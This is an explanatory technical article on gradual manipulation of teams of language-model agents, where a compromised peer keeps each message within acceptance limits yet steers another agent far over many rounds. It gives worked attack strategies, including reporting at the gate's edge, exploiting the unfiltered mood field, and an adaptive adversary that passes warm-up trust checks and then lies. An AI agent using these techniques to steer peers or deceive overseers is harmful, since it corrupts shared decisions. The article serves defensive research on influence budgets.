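# Gradual manipulation of trusted agents, and defences that budget cumulative influence

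## What agents accept from their peers, and how each update is limited

In gradual manipulation, an adversary steers an AI agent through the other agents it works with. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps and keeps some memory between them. Agents that share a task send one another findings, warnings and proposals, and each uses what it receives to update its view of the task. Many systems limit how much a single message can change that view. An adversary who controls one agent can keep every message within the limit and still, over many messages, lead another agent to a conclusion it would have rejected in a single step.

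The problem predates language models; engineers encountered it in the 2000s in programs that monitor network traffic. It matters more now that companies leave teams of agents to work together for days or weeks, with memories that persist across sessions.

### A team of three agents

Xu (2026), in *Mesh Memory Protocol*, describes such a team at SYM.BOT, a one-person startup. Three sessions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, spent 14 rounds producing short narratives as training data. One agent wrote the narratives, another scored their quality, and a third checked the work against a plan fixed before the start. Between the fourth and fifth rounds, the writing agent proposed a validation method that departed from the plan. The quality agent agreed because the method was standard practice. The compliance agent called a halt and cited the plan. The quality agent then re-read the plan and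 withdrew its agreement.

An agent's *agent state* is everything it carries from one step to the next and acts on: beliefs, memory entries, numerical vectors and settings. For a short while, the quality agent's state included the belief that the new method was fine. The other two agents are its *peers*, meaning agents whose messages it takes into account, and an *update* is a change that such a message makes to its state. A *compromised peer* is one whose messages an adversary controls while the other agents still treat it as a normal member. If an adversary had controlled the writing agent, its proposal could have been worded identically, and the quality agent would have had no more reason to object. A *reference point*, the state or data against which an agent judges a new update, stopped the change. In this case it was a document that nobody had altered along the way. Other reference points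 change because the agent recomputes them from what it has already accepted.

### Four ways to limit one update

A *per-update limit* rejects or shrinks any single update that is too large or too different from what the receiver expects. Let x be the receiver's current state and m the state or claim that a peer puts forward.

A distance gate compares m with a reference point r and turns it away beyond a threshold θ:

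accept m only if d(m, r) ≤ θ

For language-model agents, the distance d is often cosine distance. Software turns each text into a vector, and the distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. A distance of 0 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 1 means they are unrelated. A simple gate accepts a message whole if its distance is within the threshold, even if only just, and otherwise rejects it.

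Clipping refuses nothing. It keeps the direction of the proposed change Δ = m − x and shortens it to at most a length c:

Δ becomes Δ × min(1, c/‖Δ‖)

A wild claim then moves the agent no further than a moderately bold one.

A cap on a peer's weight works by averaging. The receiver moves a fraction w of the way towards the peer, and the designer bounds the fraction:

x becomes (1 − w)x + wm, with w ≤ w_max

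The size of the step is w times the gap between the two states, so the cap on w limits the step only if something else limits the gap. This is a good reason to pair the cap with a distance gate.

A limit on message rate counts messages and ignores their size:

accept at most R messages from one peer in any period of length T

Together with clipping it holds a peer to a shift of at most cR per period, though not to any total over many periods.

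### The Mesh Memory Protocol and its acceptance mechanism

The SYM.BOT team runs on the Mesh Memory Protocol, a published set of rules for how agents exchange, judge and store one another's messages. The protocol's acceptance mechanism is Symbolic-Vector Attention Fusion (SVAF), which Xu (2026) describes in *Symbolic-Vector Attention Fusion for Collective Intelligence*. The papers on the protocol and SVAF both date from April 2026. The receiver makes separate decisions about the peer and the message. The protocol evaluates the peer by comparing the two agents' states, and SVAF evaluates the message.

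Each agent makes the decision about its peer using a small neural network whose internal numbers summarise the agent's current understanding. Agents send these numbers to each other at intervals. The receiver computes the cosine distance between its own numbers and the peer's, then blends in the peer's numbers at a strength that depends on that distance. Xu calls the distance "drift", though the word more often means a slow change in one direction, whether honest or adversarial.

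| Distance between the two agents | Xu's label | Blending strength |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.25 | aligned | 0.40 |
| above 0.25, up to 0.50 | guarded | 0.15 |
| above 0.50 | rejected | 0 |

The scheme combines a two-threshold distance gate with a cap on the peer's weight. It also blends each number less strongly the less similar the two agents' values are. Suppose a number is 0.60 in the receiver and 0.45 in an aligned peer. The gap is a quarter of the larger value, so the similarity is 0.75, which reduces the blending strength from 0.40 to 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30. The receiver's number moves 30% of the way towards the peer's, to 0.555.

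A refinement scales this strength by how fast each number normally changes. Peers barely change the slow numbers, which hold an agent's expertise, but readily change the fast ones, which track mood and energy. This version's formula has a ceiling of 1.0, so whether 0.40 still caps the fast numbers depends on a scaling constant that the implementer sets.

Every message has seven fields: focus, issue, intent, motivation, commitment, perspective and mood. To decide whether to accept a message, the receiver measures how far each field lies from related entries in its own memory and combines the distances, using weights that suit its role. A compliance agent, for example, gives extra weight to commitment and focus. If every field lies closer than 0.10, the receiver discards the message as a repeat. Otherwise it accepts the message in full up to a combined distance of 0.25, accepts it at reduced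 strength up to 0.50, and refuses it beyond that. It stores its own rewritten version of each message it accepts, with a pointer to the original.

Mood is the only field the protocol delivers even when the receiver refuses the rest of the message. It delivers any non-neutral mood, on the ground that mood is useful to agents in every line of work. This may suit a music player that adapts to a tired programmer, but it also lets a peer influence, with no distance limit, an agent whose decisions depend on that peer's expressed alarm or confidence.

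### A refused peer that came closer

Because the two decisions are independent, an agent can refuse a peer and still accept what the peer writes. Xu reports a live case in which a background program called the daemon connected to an agent that collects news feeds. The distance between them was 0.936, far into the range for refusal. The daemon sent five recent messages, and the news agent accepted all five, at distances between 0.002 and 0.116. When the two next compared states, the distance had fallen to 0.468, which put the daemon in the guarded band with a blending strength of 0.15.

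Xu presents this as a strength because it lets agents with no shared history start working together. It also shows that a peer can earn weight by sending acceptable messages, which helps a compromised peer as much as an honest newcomer. Blending at strength 0 cannot have closed the gap, so the accepted messages probably did. But Xu observed only one exchange between two agents and reports no comparison run without the messages.

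Low distances, such as 0.002, are also weaker evidence of agreement than they look. In the simpler version of SVAF, which is the practical default, the receiver compares a field with an average that includes the incoming message as well as its own memory. Memory entries unlike the message get little or no weight in that average. Both choices lower the measured distance.

A trained version of SVAF replaces the thresholds with a neural classifier, which is not bound by the published limits. Xu's protocol paper includes a message that one agent accepted as "aligned" at a combined distance of 0.61, although the threshold rule refuses messages above 0.50. Xu attributes this to the classifier letting the unfamiliar fields through at very low strength. On held-out examples, the trained version correctly refused 70.5% of the messages marked for refusal and let the rest in at full or reduced strength,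 compared with 63.2% correctly refused by the simpler version. The test messages were ordinary ones from stories that a language model had written, labelled according to rules, and none were designed to evade refusal.

All of these results come from the system's own developer, Xu, who is the founder and sole operator of SYM.BOT. The SVAF deployment had seven nodes and one user, and the team in the protocol paper had three agents, all running the same model. Neither paper reports a trial with a compromised peer.

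The protocol paper by Xu lists state poisoning, the corruption of an agent's state by hostile input, among the threats that the specification mitigates, and attributes the mitigation to the limits on blending. Its section on open problems concedes that no formal analysis bounds the damage from coordinated peers who calibrate their messages to pass the thresholds. These statements are consistent only if "state poisoning" means a push too large to pass the thresholds, which leaves gradual manipulation among the open problems.

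### Where the idea comes from

"Boiling frog" attacks are named after the popular tale of a frog that leaps out of hot water but stays in water that warms slowly. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) used the name for attacks on a network monitor that learns normal traffic from past data. An adversary who raised the traffic volume by 5% a week for three weeks gained a 50% chance of hiding a later attack, compared with 4% when the monitor learned from clean data. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) presented a defence for the same family of monitors.

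*The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, 2009) is a closer precedent for the agent problem because the victims take updates from peers. In the networks studied, each computer assigns itself coordinates so that the distance between two computers' coordinates predicts the delay between them. Each computer adjusts its coordinates based on what its peers report. A distance gate discards reports that fall outside a region built from earlier reports. The attackers kept their reports inside that region and shifted them a little each time.

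With 5% of the machines lying in this way, the median error in predicted delay reached 28% after two hours and 57% after 14, compared with 11% in a network without attackers. As a baseline, Chan-Tin and colleagues cite an earlier attack in which over a tenth of the machines sent random coordinates to a system without any gate. The median error there peaked at 22%, so the gradual attack did more harm even though the system it targeted had a gate. Coordinates are only a few numbers, though, and a language model's beliefs may not shift as smoothly.

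### The threat model

The adversary controls what one or more peers send and when they send it. It may also run several Sybil identities, which appear to be separate peers. It does not control the target's model or code, cannot write directly to the target's memory, and can influence honest peers only through the messages it sends.

A cautious defender also assumes that the adversary knows the limits. The Mesh Memory Protocol publishes its default thresholds and its code, and its agents routinely send each other the numbers that the gate compares, so a compromised peer does not have to guess the target's current values. The protocol also does not yet cryptographically sign each message, so when one agent forwards another's message, the claim about who wrote it depends on the identity of the connection.

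The adversary wants to cause *displacement*, the distance between the target's state and the state it would have had without the compromised peers. It may aim for a particular belief or setting, or for any state bad enough to make the agent useless. Chan-Tin and colleagues tested versions of both aims by dragging chosen machines towards a chosen point and by splitting a network into two halves that misjudged the distance between them. The adversary respects the per-update limit because it also wants to remain a member in good standing.

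Some other attacks can look like gradual manipulation. In a single overt injection, one message carries the whole attack, such as an instruction to send money or reveal a password, so a filter has one suspicious item to find. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that leave hostile material in an agent's memory or saved skills, where it does no visible harm until a later, innocent request sets it off. One successful plant is enough for such an attack, whereas gradual manipulation needs many updates, each of which shifts the agent's state a little before the next arrives.

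Honest change is the hardest to tell apart from manipulation. Agents exchange messages to learn from one another, so their beliefs should sometimes change. The quality agent at SYM.BOT correctly reversed its belief about the validation method within one exchange. A slow shift can also be proper if the task itself is changing. By definition, honest change adds nothing to displacement, but displacement is measured against the state the agent would have reached without the compromised peers. A defender can find that state in a laboratory by rerunning the test without those peers, but in a working system the defender sees only the messages and the state they produced.

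## How small accepted changes add up

A limit on each update bounds the total change only if every update is measured from the same reference point. Many agents instead decide whether to accept a message by comparing it with their own current state. Each accepted message changes that state, so it also affects which messages the agent will accept next.

### A gate that travels with the agent

Suppose an agent's state is a single number that starts at 0, and the agent uses two default settings from the protocol that Xu describes, a distance threshold of 0.25 and a blending strength of 0.40. If a peer reports 0.25, the report is within the threshold, and the agent moves 40% of the way, to 0.10. The threshold is now measured from 0.10, so in the next round the peer can report 0.35 and move the agent to 0.20. If the peer always reports 0.25 above the agent's current state, the agent moves by 0.10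 each round and reaches 1.0 after ten rounds. The agent would have rejected a report of 1.0 in the first round, because the protocol blends in nothing that is more than 0.50 from the agent's current state.

Reports further from the agent's current position would move it more slowly. At a distance of 0.50, the blending strength drops to 0.15, so each round would move the agent by only 0.075.

For any threshold θ and weight w, a peer that stays θ ahead for k rounds moves the agent by

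total = k × w × θ

Halving the threshold only doubles the number of rounds the adversary needs. If the gate instead measures every report from the starting point, the peer can never report more than 0.25, and the agent can never pass that value. After ten rounds, the agent has reached 0.2485.

This calculation describes an idealised agent and does not come from a reported experiment. Xu's protocol damps the blending further, and it measures cosine distances, which can't simply be added together. A cosine distance of 0.25 corresponds to a turn of about 41 degrees. Two such turns in the same plane make about 83 degrees, which is a distance of 0.875 rather than 0.50. The discrepancy is proportionally larger with small steps, because cosine distance grows with the square of a small angle. Ten turns of 0.001 each, all in the same direction, produce a total distance of about 0.098, almost a hundred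 times the single step, so a log that contains only small distances can cover a large overall change.

### Directed steps and random steps

Honest peers also make small errors, often in every message, but these errors seldom move an agent far. If an agent takes 100 steps of 0.01 in the same direction, it moves by 1.0. If each step is instead equally likely to go up or down, independently of the others, the agent typically ends up only about 0.1 from where it started.

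The square of the sum of 100 random steps of 0.01 contains the 100 squared steps and the products of every pair of different steps. These products are as often negative as positive, so they average to zero. That leaves 100 × 0.01² = 0.01, whose square root, 0.1, is the typical size of the total. In general, N steps of size s total Ns when they align and about s√N when they are random. For 10,000 steps of 0.01, the totals are 100 and about 1.

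Testing a per-update limit with noisy but honest peers produces a smaller total change than an adversary could cause under the same limit, so the result is a poor guide to what an adversary could do.

The adversary also does not need to push every time. Suppose 55 steps in every 100 go up and 45 go down. After 100 steps of 0.01, the average net movement is 0.10, about the same as the random scatter, so the push is hard to tell from noise. After 10,000 steps, the average net movement is 10, while the scatter is only about 1. Honest errors can build up the same way if they share a cause, as they might among agents that all run the same language model and misread the same document.

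### How the averaging rule sets the speed

How quickly a directed push moves an agent depends on how much weight each new input carries. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked this out for a simple network monitor. The monitor keeps the mean of past data points, called the centroid, and raises an alarm at any new point more than a fixed radius away. It updates the mean with the points it accepts. Kloft and Laskov assume that the adversary knows the algorithm and the centroid's current position, and can send new points but cannot alter old ones.

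Under these rules, the adversary's best move is always to place the next point on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction it wants the centre to go. Kloft and Laskov measure progress, D, as the distance the centre has moved in that direction, in units of the acceptance radius.

Consider first a monitor that never forgets. It starts with n points, and the adversary then supplies every input. The first hostile point moves the centre by 1/(n + 1) of a radius, the second by 1/(n + 2), and so on, because each newcomer joins a larger crowd. After i points the total is

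D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

Turned round, the inequality gives the number of points the adversary has to send:

i ≥ n(e^D − 1)

The effort grows exponentially with the distance. Nelson and Joseph first obtained this result in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov proved it in another way.

Monitors are updated so that they can follow legitimate change, but a monitor that keeps all its past data also gets steadily worse at this. Designers therefore often use a moving average, which gives every new point the same weight. With a weight of 1/n, each hostile point moves the centre by 1/n of a radius, however many came before it, so D = i/n after i hostile points. An agent that moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each message follows the same rule.

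The table compares the two rules for n = 100, which corresponds to a moving average with a rate of 0.01.

| Distance in radii | Inputs required, mean over all history | Inputs required, moving average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 20 | 18 |
| 1 | 172 | 100 |
| 2 | 639 | 200 |
| 3 | 1,909 | 300 |
| 5 | 14,742 | 500 |

A long memory gives real protection over long distances but almost none over short ones. It also sets no upper limit, because the logarithm keeps growing, though more and more slowly.

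Kloft and Laskov also studied other rules for discarding data. A monitor that holds n points and drops a random one whenever a new point arrives moves at i/n on average, and they argue that dropping the oldest point is no safer. They considered it more promising to drop the stored point most similar to the new one, because this preserves variety. In simulations with 100 stored points, however, this monitor also moved at a steady rate, which rose with the number of dimensions. In high dimensions it was less secure than the plain moving average. This suggests that the method may work poorly for agents whose states are long vectors, although the simulated data came from a simple bell-shaped distribution.

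They also tested this monitor on real web traffic, with 250 stored requests and 20 kinds of attack on web servers. The adversary supplied all the new inputs. To get an attack accepted as normal, the adversary never had to send more than 35% as many requests as the monitor had stored.

### How honest inputs hold the centre back

An adversary rarely supplies every input. In the next version of the model, each input independently comes from the adversary with probability v. Honest inputs come from one fixed distribution whose mean is the starting centre, and all of them lie within one radius of it. For now, the monitor accepts every honest input, however far the centre has moved. Kloft and Laskov call this assumption artificial.

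With a moving average of weight 1/n, a hostile input pushes the centre forward by 1/n of a radius. An honest input pulls it back by D/n on average, because the honest inputs lie, on average, D radii behind. The expected change per input is therefore

(v − (1 − v)D)/n

The centre's expected movement reaches zero at D = v/(1 − v). The gate limits each adversarial push to one radius, while the pull of honest inputs strengthens with distance, so the two eventually balance. An adversary that sends 10% of the inputs moves the centre by an average of 0.11 radii, and one that sends 40% by 0.67, however long it continues. The weight 1/n affects only the speed of this average movement. With n = 100 and v = 10%, the centre covers 95% of its final distance in about 330 inputs. Individual runs vary around these averages, but Kloft and Laskov prove that the variation shrinks towards zero as n and the number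 of inputs grow.

The share v is a fraction of inputs, not of peers. One compromised peer in a group of ten supplies 10% of the inputs if all ten send equally often. If it sends six times as often as each of the others, it supplies 40% and causes six times as much displacement.

The formula holds only while the gate keeps accepting the honest inputs. If those inputs all sit at the starting centre and v exceeds one half, the centre moves more than one radius away from them. The monitor then starts rejecting them, and nothing limits how far the centre can move.

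When honest inputs are more spread out, the gate starts refusing some of them much sooner. Suppose half of them lie 0.8 radii from the start in the direction of the attack, and half lie 0.8 radii away in the opposite direction. Once the centre has moved 0.2 radii, the gate refuses the far half, which are the inputs that pull hardest against the attack. With a hostile share of 15%, the centre settles at 0.18 and the gate still accepts all the honest inputs. At 20%, the centre passes 0.2 on its way to 0.25, and the gate refuses the far half. The remaining honest inputs now pull the centre forward, and it settles at 1.3, about seven times as far from the start as with a 15% share.

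Kloft and Laskov's main theorem covers this case by adding a safeguard. The monitor may refuse at most a share α of the honest inputs. If it would refuse more, it reloads a safe earlier state and stops learning. With honest inputs spread symmetrically around the start, the expected displacement is then at most

(v + α(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − α))

For v = 10% and α = 0.5%, this is 0.117, hardly more than before. The safeguard would have caught the 20% attack as soon as the far half dropped out, but it requires a reliable estimate of how many honest inputs the gate is rejecting. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back incoming data, perhaps for a day, until the estimate is good enough, though an agent that must act on a message immediately can't wait.

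On the web traffic, the theory's predictions closely matched the simulations. For one attack on a Microsoft web server, the theory predicted a critical share of 15.2%, and the simulated attack failed when the adversary supplied 14% of the inputs and succeeded at 16%. Across the 20 kinds of attack, the critical shares ranged from about 5% to 15%. They were this low because the attacks lay close to the edge of normal traffic, so the centre had to move by less than 0.18 radii.

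Kloft and Laskov point out that such shares would be hard to achieve on a busy website. But in a team of ten agents, one compromised agent supplies 10% of the messages just by taking its turn.

### When honest peers move too

Unlike the honest inputs in that model, which don't depend on the centre, agents in a team respond to one another. An adversary that moves one agent therefore also moves part of the evidence that should have pulled that agent back. Researchers who study how opinions spread among people have modelled this situation.

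Krause defined the bounded-confidence model in 1997, and Hegselmann and Krause analysed it at length in 2002. Every agent holds an opinion between 0 and 1, and in each round it adopts the average of all opinions within a distance ε of its own, including its own. In the terms used here, each agent applies a distance gate whose reference point is its current opinion.

In *Optimal Opinion Control*, Hegselmann, König and colleagues (2014) added one agent, the controller, that does not follow the rules. It may state any opinion in each round, and the other agents treat that as its real opinion. In their "campaign problem", the controller tries to bring as many agents' opinions as possible into a target interval by a given round.

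Hegselmann and colleagues prove that one controller can bring all n agents to a chosen opinion within (2n + 1)/ε + 2 rounds, as long as the starting opinions and the target lie at least ε from either end of the scale. The controller first stays ε above the lowest agent and draws it upwards until all the agents lie within ε of one another, at which point they merge into a single opinion. It then stays ε ahead of the merged group, which follows by ε/(n + 1) a round. For 11 agents and a radius ε of 0.15, the limit is 155 rounds.

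The controller in that example supplies one of 12 opinions, or 8.3%. If the other 11 were honest inputs of the kind Kloft and Laskov assume, the displacement would stop at 0.09 radii, or 0.014 on the opinion scale. The merged group moves almost that far, 0.0125, every round and keeps moving. The 11 members don't hold it back because each compares its opinion only with those of others who have moved just as far.

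Without a gate, the controller does not have to be gradual. Hegselmann and colleagues also treat an older model in which each agent takes a weighted average of everyone's opinions, however distant. The controller repeats the target opinion every round. If every agent gives the controller a weight of at least 1/12, the largest possible distance from the target shrinks by a twelfth each round, and after 35 rounds all the agents are within 0.05 of the target. A gate forces an adversary to go step by step, which takes longer and leaves more messages to inspect.

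A deadline limits how many agents a campaign can bring into a target interval. Hegselmann and colleagues studied a case with 11 agents spaced evenly from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.15, and a target interval from 0.375 to 0.625. Three agents start inside. The best possible three-round campaign ends with five inside, and the best six-round campaign with six. For ten rounds, they found a campaign that brings in all 11, though agents within reach of one another would have drawn together somewhat without it. For seven to nine rounds, they could not determine the best possible result, even with commercial optimisation software.

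They also drew five random populations of 11 agents, each starting with one to three agents inside the target. The best ten-round campaigns the software found in an hour ended with two, nine, three, two and seven agents inside, so a short campaign often achieves very little.

In the solutions that were proved optimal, the early statements sit exactly at the confidence distance from some chosen agent, just as the best hostile inputs sit on the edge of the monitor's accepted region. Small numerical errors can therefore change the result. One early campaign appeared to win ten agents, but won only four when it was recomputed with exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. An adversary in a hurry would need to know every opinion almost perfectly, but one with more time can follow the two-stage method from the proof, which requires no optimisation.

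The model leaves out much that matters in a team of language-model agents. In the model, every agent hears every other, all opinions within the radius count equally, and each opinion is a single number. The agents also have no information except one another's opinions.

### What puts a ceiling on the total

That last feature is easy to change by having each of the 11 agents give nine tenths of its weight to the group average and one tenth to its own fixed evidence, such as a measurement or the original plan. The controller still pushes the merged group by up to 0.0125 a round, but the evidence now pulls it back by a tenth of its displacement. The push and pull balance at a displacement of about 0.11. If the agents divide their weight equally between the group and the evidence, the maximum displacement falls to 0.0125.

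Engineers use the same principle to keep learning systems stable when there is no adversary. In *Bounded Coupled AI Learning Dynamics in Tri-Hierarchical Drone Swarms*, Bychkov (2026) studies drones whose control programs adjust their own weights many times a second. He limits the size of each adjustment and assumes a decay term that keeps shrinking the weights towards zero. Under these and several other conditions, he proves that the total error stays bounded, and his numerical examples indicate that breaking a single condition can let it grow without limit. Decay works because it always pulls the weights back towards the same point. If each adjustment is at most p and each step removes a fraction λ of the accumulated change, the total cannot exceed p/λ, even if every adjustment is in the same direction. For example, adjustments of 0.01 with a decay of 5% can never add up to more than 0.2.

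A fixed reference point also limits legitimate change. The agent whose gate measured from 0 would have stayed within 0.25 of its starting point even if the right answer had moved to 0.30. Someone then has to reset the reference point, and if they reset it to the agent's current position, it becomes a moving reference point again, though a slower one.

An agent can follow real change if it gets honest evidence from a source the adversary has not already influenced and the gate keeps admitting that evidence. A small team whose members mostly read one another's messages may have little such evidence.

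A cap on each peer's total influence works even without such evidence. In the opening example, a cap of 0.30 would have stopped the peer after three rounds, although each of its reports had passed the gate. To enforce the cap, the agent has to track how much each peer contributed to each change in its state.

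## How trust and position in the network enlarge a peer's influence

Two compromised peers can send identical messages and do very different amounts of harm, because one may be more trusted than the other or positioned to relay more of the team's messages. A record of each peer's influence has to account for both trust and position.

### An agent that keeps part of its first view

In 1990 Friedkin and Johnsen published a model of how people in a group revise their opinions. It extends the averaging model without a gate from the last section by letting an agent stay attached to the view it started with. In each round

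next belief = γ × initial belief + (1 − γ)α × current belief + (1 − γ)(1 − α) × average of neighbours' beliefs

Each belief is a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a claim is true. The stubbornness γ is the share of each new belief that comes from the agent's initial belief. The self-weight α divides the rest between the agent's current belief and a weighted average of its neighbours' beliefs. In that average, w is the trust weight the agent gives a particular neighbour, and an agent's trust weights add up to 1.

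An agent with stubbornness 0.2, self-weight 0.5 and an initial belief of 0.1 has one neighbour, which always reports 1. After one round the agent's belief is 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.40 = 0.46. After two rounds it is 0.60, and it settles at 0.70, where the pulls of the initial belief and the neighbour balance. With stubbornness 0, nothing pulls the belief back towards 0.1, so it ends at 1.

Lowering the neighbour's weight per round doesn't prevent this if the stubbornness, γ, is 0. It helps only in proportion to γ, because in the long run the neighbour's belief and the initial belief are weighted in the ratio (1 − γ)(1 − α) to γ.

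| Stubbornness | Self-weight | Neighbour's weight per round | Final belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.008 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |

The last agent moves by 1% of the remaining gap each round and needs about 450 rounds to pass 0.99. A designer who watched it for 20 rounds would see its belief reach only 0.26 and might conclude that a weight of 1% is safe.

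### Does the model describe language-model agents?

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) tested the Friedkin–Johnsen model on groups of language-model agents that discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. One hundred questions required common sense, and another hundred were about which software tool suits a request. In every round, each agent gave an answer, its reasons and a probability for each option. The researchers afterwards used these probabilities to fit the parameters of the Friedkin–Johnsen equation, which the agents did not use themselves.

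Across six language models and both sets of questions, the fitted equation accounted for between 85% and 98% of the variation in the reported beliefs. It fit Gemini 3 Flash best and Ministral-3-14B, the smallest model, worst. When the researchers fitted the parameters to rounds up to the seventh and predicted the last three, the equation accounted for 77% to 97% of the variation.

The prediction test may be easier than it looks. Abedini and colleagues note that beliefs usually settle in fewer than ten rounds, so there may be little change left to predict by the eighth round. An agent's stated probabilities may also differ from what drives its answers. Still, a linear equation with only a few parameters describes these discussions well, so its predictions about adversaries are worth testing.

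### The same adversary in three positions

One agent in each group was the adversary, instructed to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer in every round and to argue against its peers. It stated its full position from the start and faced no gate, so the experiment shows how repeated pressure accumulates but not whether an adversary could stay within a per-update limit.

The groups had three arrangements. In the fully connected group, every agent heard every other. The other two were stars, in which one agent was the hub and the others, the leaves, heard only the hub. The adversary was the hub in one star and a leaf in the other.

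For each arrangement, Abedini and colleagues derived the adversary's share of the group's final average belief. Let N be the number of agents, w the trust weight that an honest agent gives the adversary when it hears it directly, and ψ the long-run weight of peers as against the initial belief, which is two thirds for the first agent in the table above. The adversary never changes its mind. Its share is then

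- at the hub: 1/N + (N − 1)ψ/N
- in a fully connected group: 1/N + w(N − 1)ψ / (N(1 − ψ(1 − w)))
- on a leaf: 1/N + wψ(1 + (N − 2)ψ) / (N(1 − ψ²(1 − w)))

The next table compares these shares, calculated with ψ = 2/3 and w = 1/5, with the attack success rates that Abedini and colleagues measured. Both are for six agents. Abedini and colleagues took the questions that every honest agent got right without an adversary, and counted how often an honest agent started with the right answer and finished with a wrong one.

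| Adversary's position | Calculated share of the final average | Measured attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Fully connected group | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Leaf of a star | 0.29 | 0.24 |

The numbers in the two columns are close partly by luck, because the columns measure different things and the calculation uses the worked example's parameters rather than fitted ones. The theory does predict the order, which held across the six models, although some models were far more vulnerable than others.

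The trust weight w does not appear in the formula for the hub because each leaf hears only the hub and has no other peer to trust more. With six agents, an adversary at the hub outweighs all the honest agents together whenever ψ exceeds 0.4. With ψ = 2/3, an adversary in a fully connected group would need a third of every honest agent's trust to do the same, and an adversary on a leaf would need 71% of the hub's trust. Many agent systems are stars, in which a coordinating agent hands out tasks and collects the results. Limiting how far the other agents trust the coordinator changes little in these systems unless those agents have another source.

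In the experiments, adding honest agents to grow groups from four to eight generally lowered the adversary's success rate, though least when the adversary was at the hub. According to the theory, the added agents dilute the adversary's influence. If honest agents trust all their peers equally, the adversary's share of influence approaches zero in a very large group, except at the hub, where it stays at ψ. If the adversary keeps a fifth of the trust however many peers join, its share levels off at 0.29 in a fully connected group and 0.14 on a leaf.

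### What stubbornness costs

Abedini and colleagues also instructed the honest agents to be more stubborn or more persuasive. Both changes generally lowered the adversary's success rate. Persuasiveness did so more consistently, presumably because a persuasive honest agent draws attention away from the adversary. Ministral-3-14B remained highly vulnerable whatever its instructions said. They suggest that a model this small can't maintain an assigned character for ten rounds.

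Stubborn agents are also harder to bring to agreement, which Abedini and colleagues argue from the model but do not measure. For example, suppose two honest agents, each with a self-weight of 0.5, start at 0.1 and 0.9 and hear only each other. With stubbornness 0 they meet at 0.5, with 0.2 they stop 0.16 apart, and with 0.5 they stop 0.40 apart. Against the neighbour that always reports 1, increasing stubbornness from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the final belief from 0.70 to 0.40. Stubbornness also gives an honest but mistaken agent more influence on the outcome, so making every member of a team stubborn protects the team's errors as well as its correct beliefs.

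### Trust that the adversary can earn

Because of these drawbacks, Abedini and colleagues preferred to lower only the adversary's trust weight. In their defence, the system's owner asks the agents some questions with known answers. The system scores each agent on the answer it gives before hearing from its peers, attaches these scores to the agents' messages, and tells the receivers to follow high-scoring peers rather than the majority. The weights are therefore advice to a language model, which may not follow them exactly.

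The researchers compared three versions. In the first, the warm-up, agents answer ten questions in advance, and each agent's trust score is fixed at the square of its accuracy. An agent that gets 80% right receives 0.64. In the second, every agent starts at 0.5 and the owner updates the scores using a random 20% of the real questions. The third combines the warm-up with these random checks.

An adaptive adversary recognises the warm-up questions, answers them correctly and then starts lying. Abedini and colleagues regard this as the worst case, because a real adversary might not know when the warm-up happens. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over the three arrangements.

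| Model | No trust scores | Warm-up | Random checks | Warm-up, adaptive adversary | Warm-up and checks, adaptive adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

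The scores usually worked against the ordinary adversary. Abedini and colleagues describe a fall for every model, but their figure for MiniMax-M2.5 rose from 0.10 to 0.16 under random checks.

Fixed trust scores were far worse than none against the adaptive adversary. GPT-OSS-120B went from the least vulnerable of the five models to the most vulnerable, probably because it followed the instruction to rely on trusted peers so faithfully. Adding random checks undid much of the damage, but three of the five models still did worse than with no trust scores.

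All three versions also score an agent's initial answer, so an adversary could answer correctly at first, change its answer during the discussion and keep its full score. The experiments did not test this weakness. Abedini and colleagues mention the related risk of an adversary that cares about only a few decisions and behaves well on everything the owner checks.

### Evidence that adds up across a network

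In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, agents average their beliefs and receive no new information. Agents that keep making observations should instead add up evidence. *Log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds of a claim, is a convenient scale for this because independent pieces of evidence add. Even odds correspond to 0, and odds of two to one correspond to 0.69.

In log-linear social learning, each agent makes a private observation every round and adds the evidence to its log-odds. It then adopts a weighted average of its own log-odds and its neighbours'. *Social Learning Under Inferential Attacks* (Ntemos, Bordignon and colleagues, 2020) studies a network in which some agents deliberately misread their own observations but follow every other rule so that they blend in.

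In the long run, each agent's evidence counts in proportion to its centrality u. This number measures how far an agent's contributions spread through the whole network, directly and through others, and the centralities of all agents add up to 1. Let e be the average evidence for the truth that an honest agent adds per round, and f the average evidence for the false claim that a compromised agent adds. Ntemos and colleagues prove that every agent becomes certain of the truth if

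sum of u × e over honest agents > sum of u × f over compromised agents

and that every agent becomes certain of the false claim if the inequality points the other way.

Unlike the Friedkin–Johnsen agent that settled at 0.70, this network does not settle at an intermediate value. A surplus of false evidence of only 0.01 per round adds up to 10 after 1,000 rounds, which turns even odds into 22,000 to one. A limit on the evidence that one agent may add per round therefore protects the network only if it reverses the inequality.

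Suppose the limit is 3. If honest observations are right 80% of the time, each supplies evidence of 0.83 on average, and compromised agents need more than 22% of the total centrality to mislead everyone. If honest observations are right 95% of the time, each supplies 2.65 on average, and that share rises to 47%.

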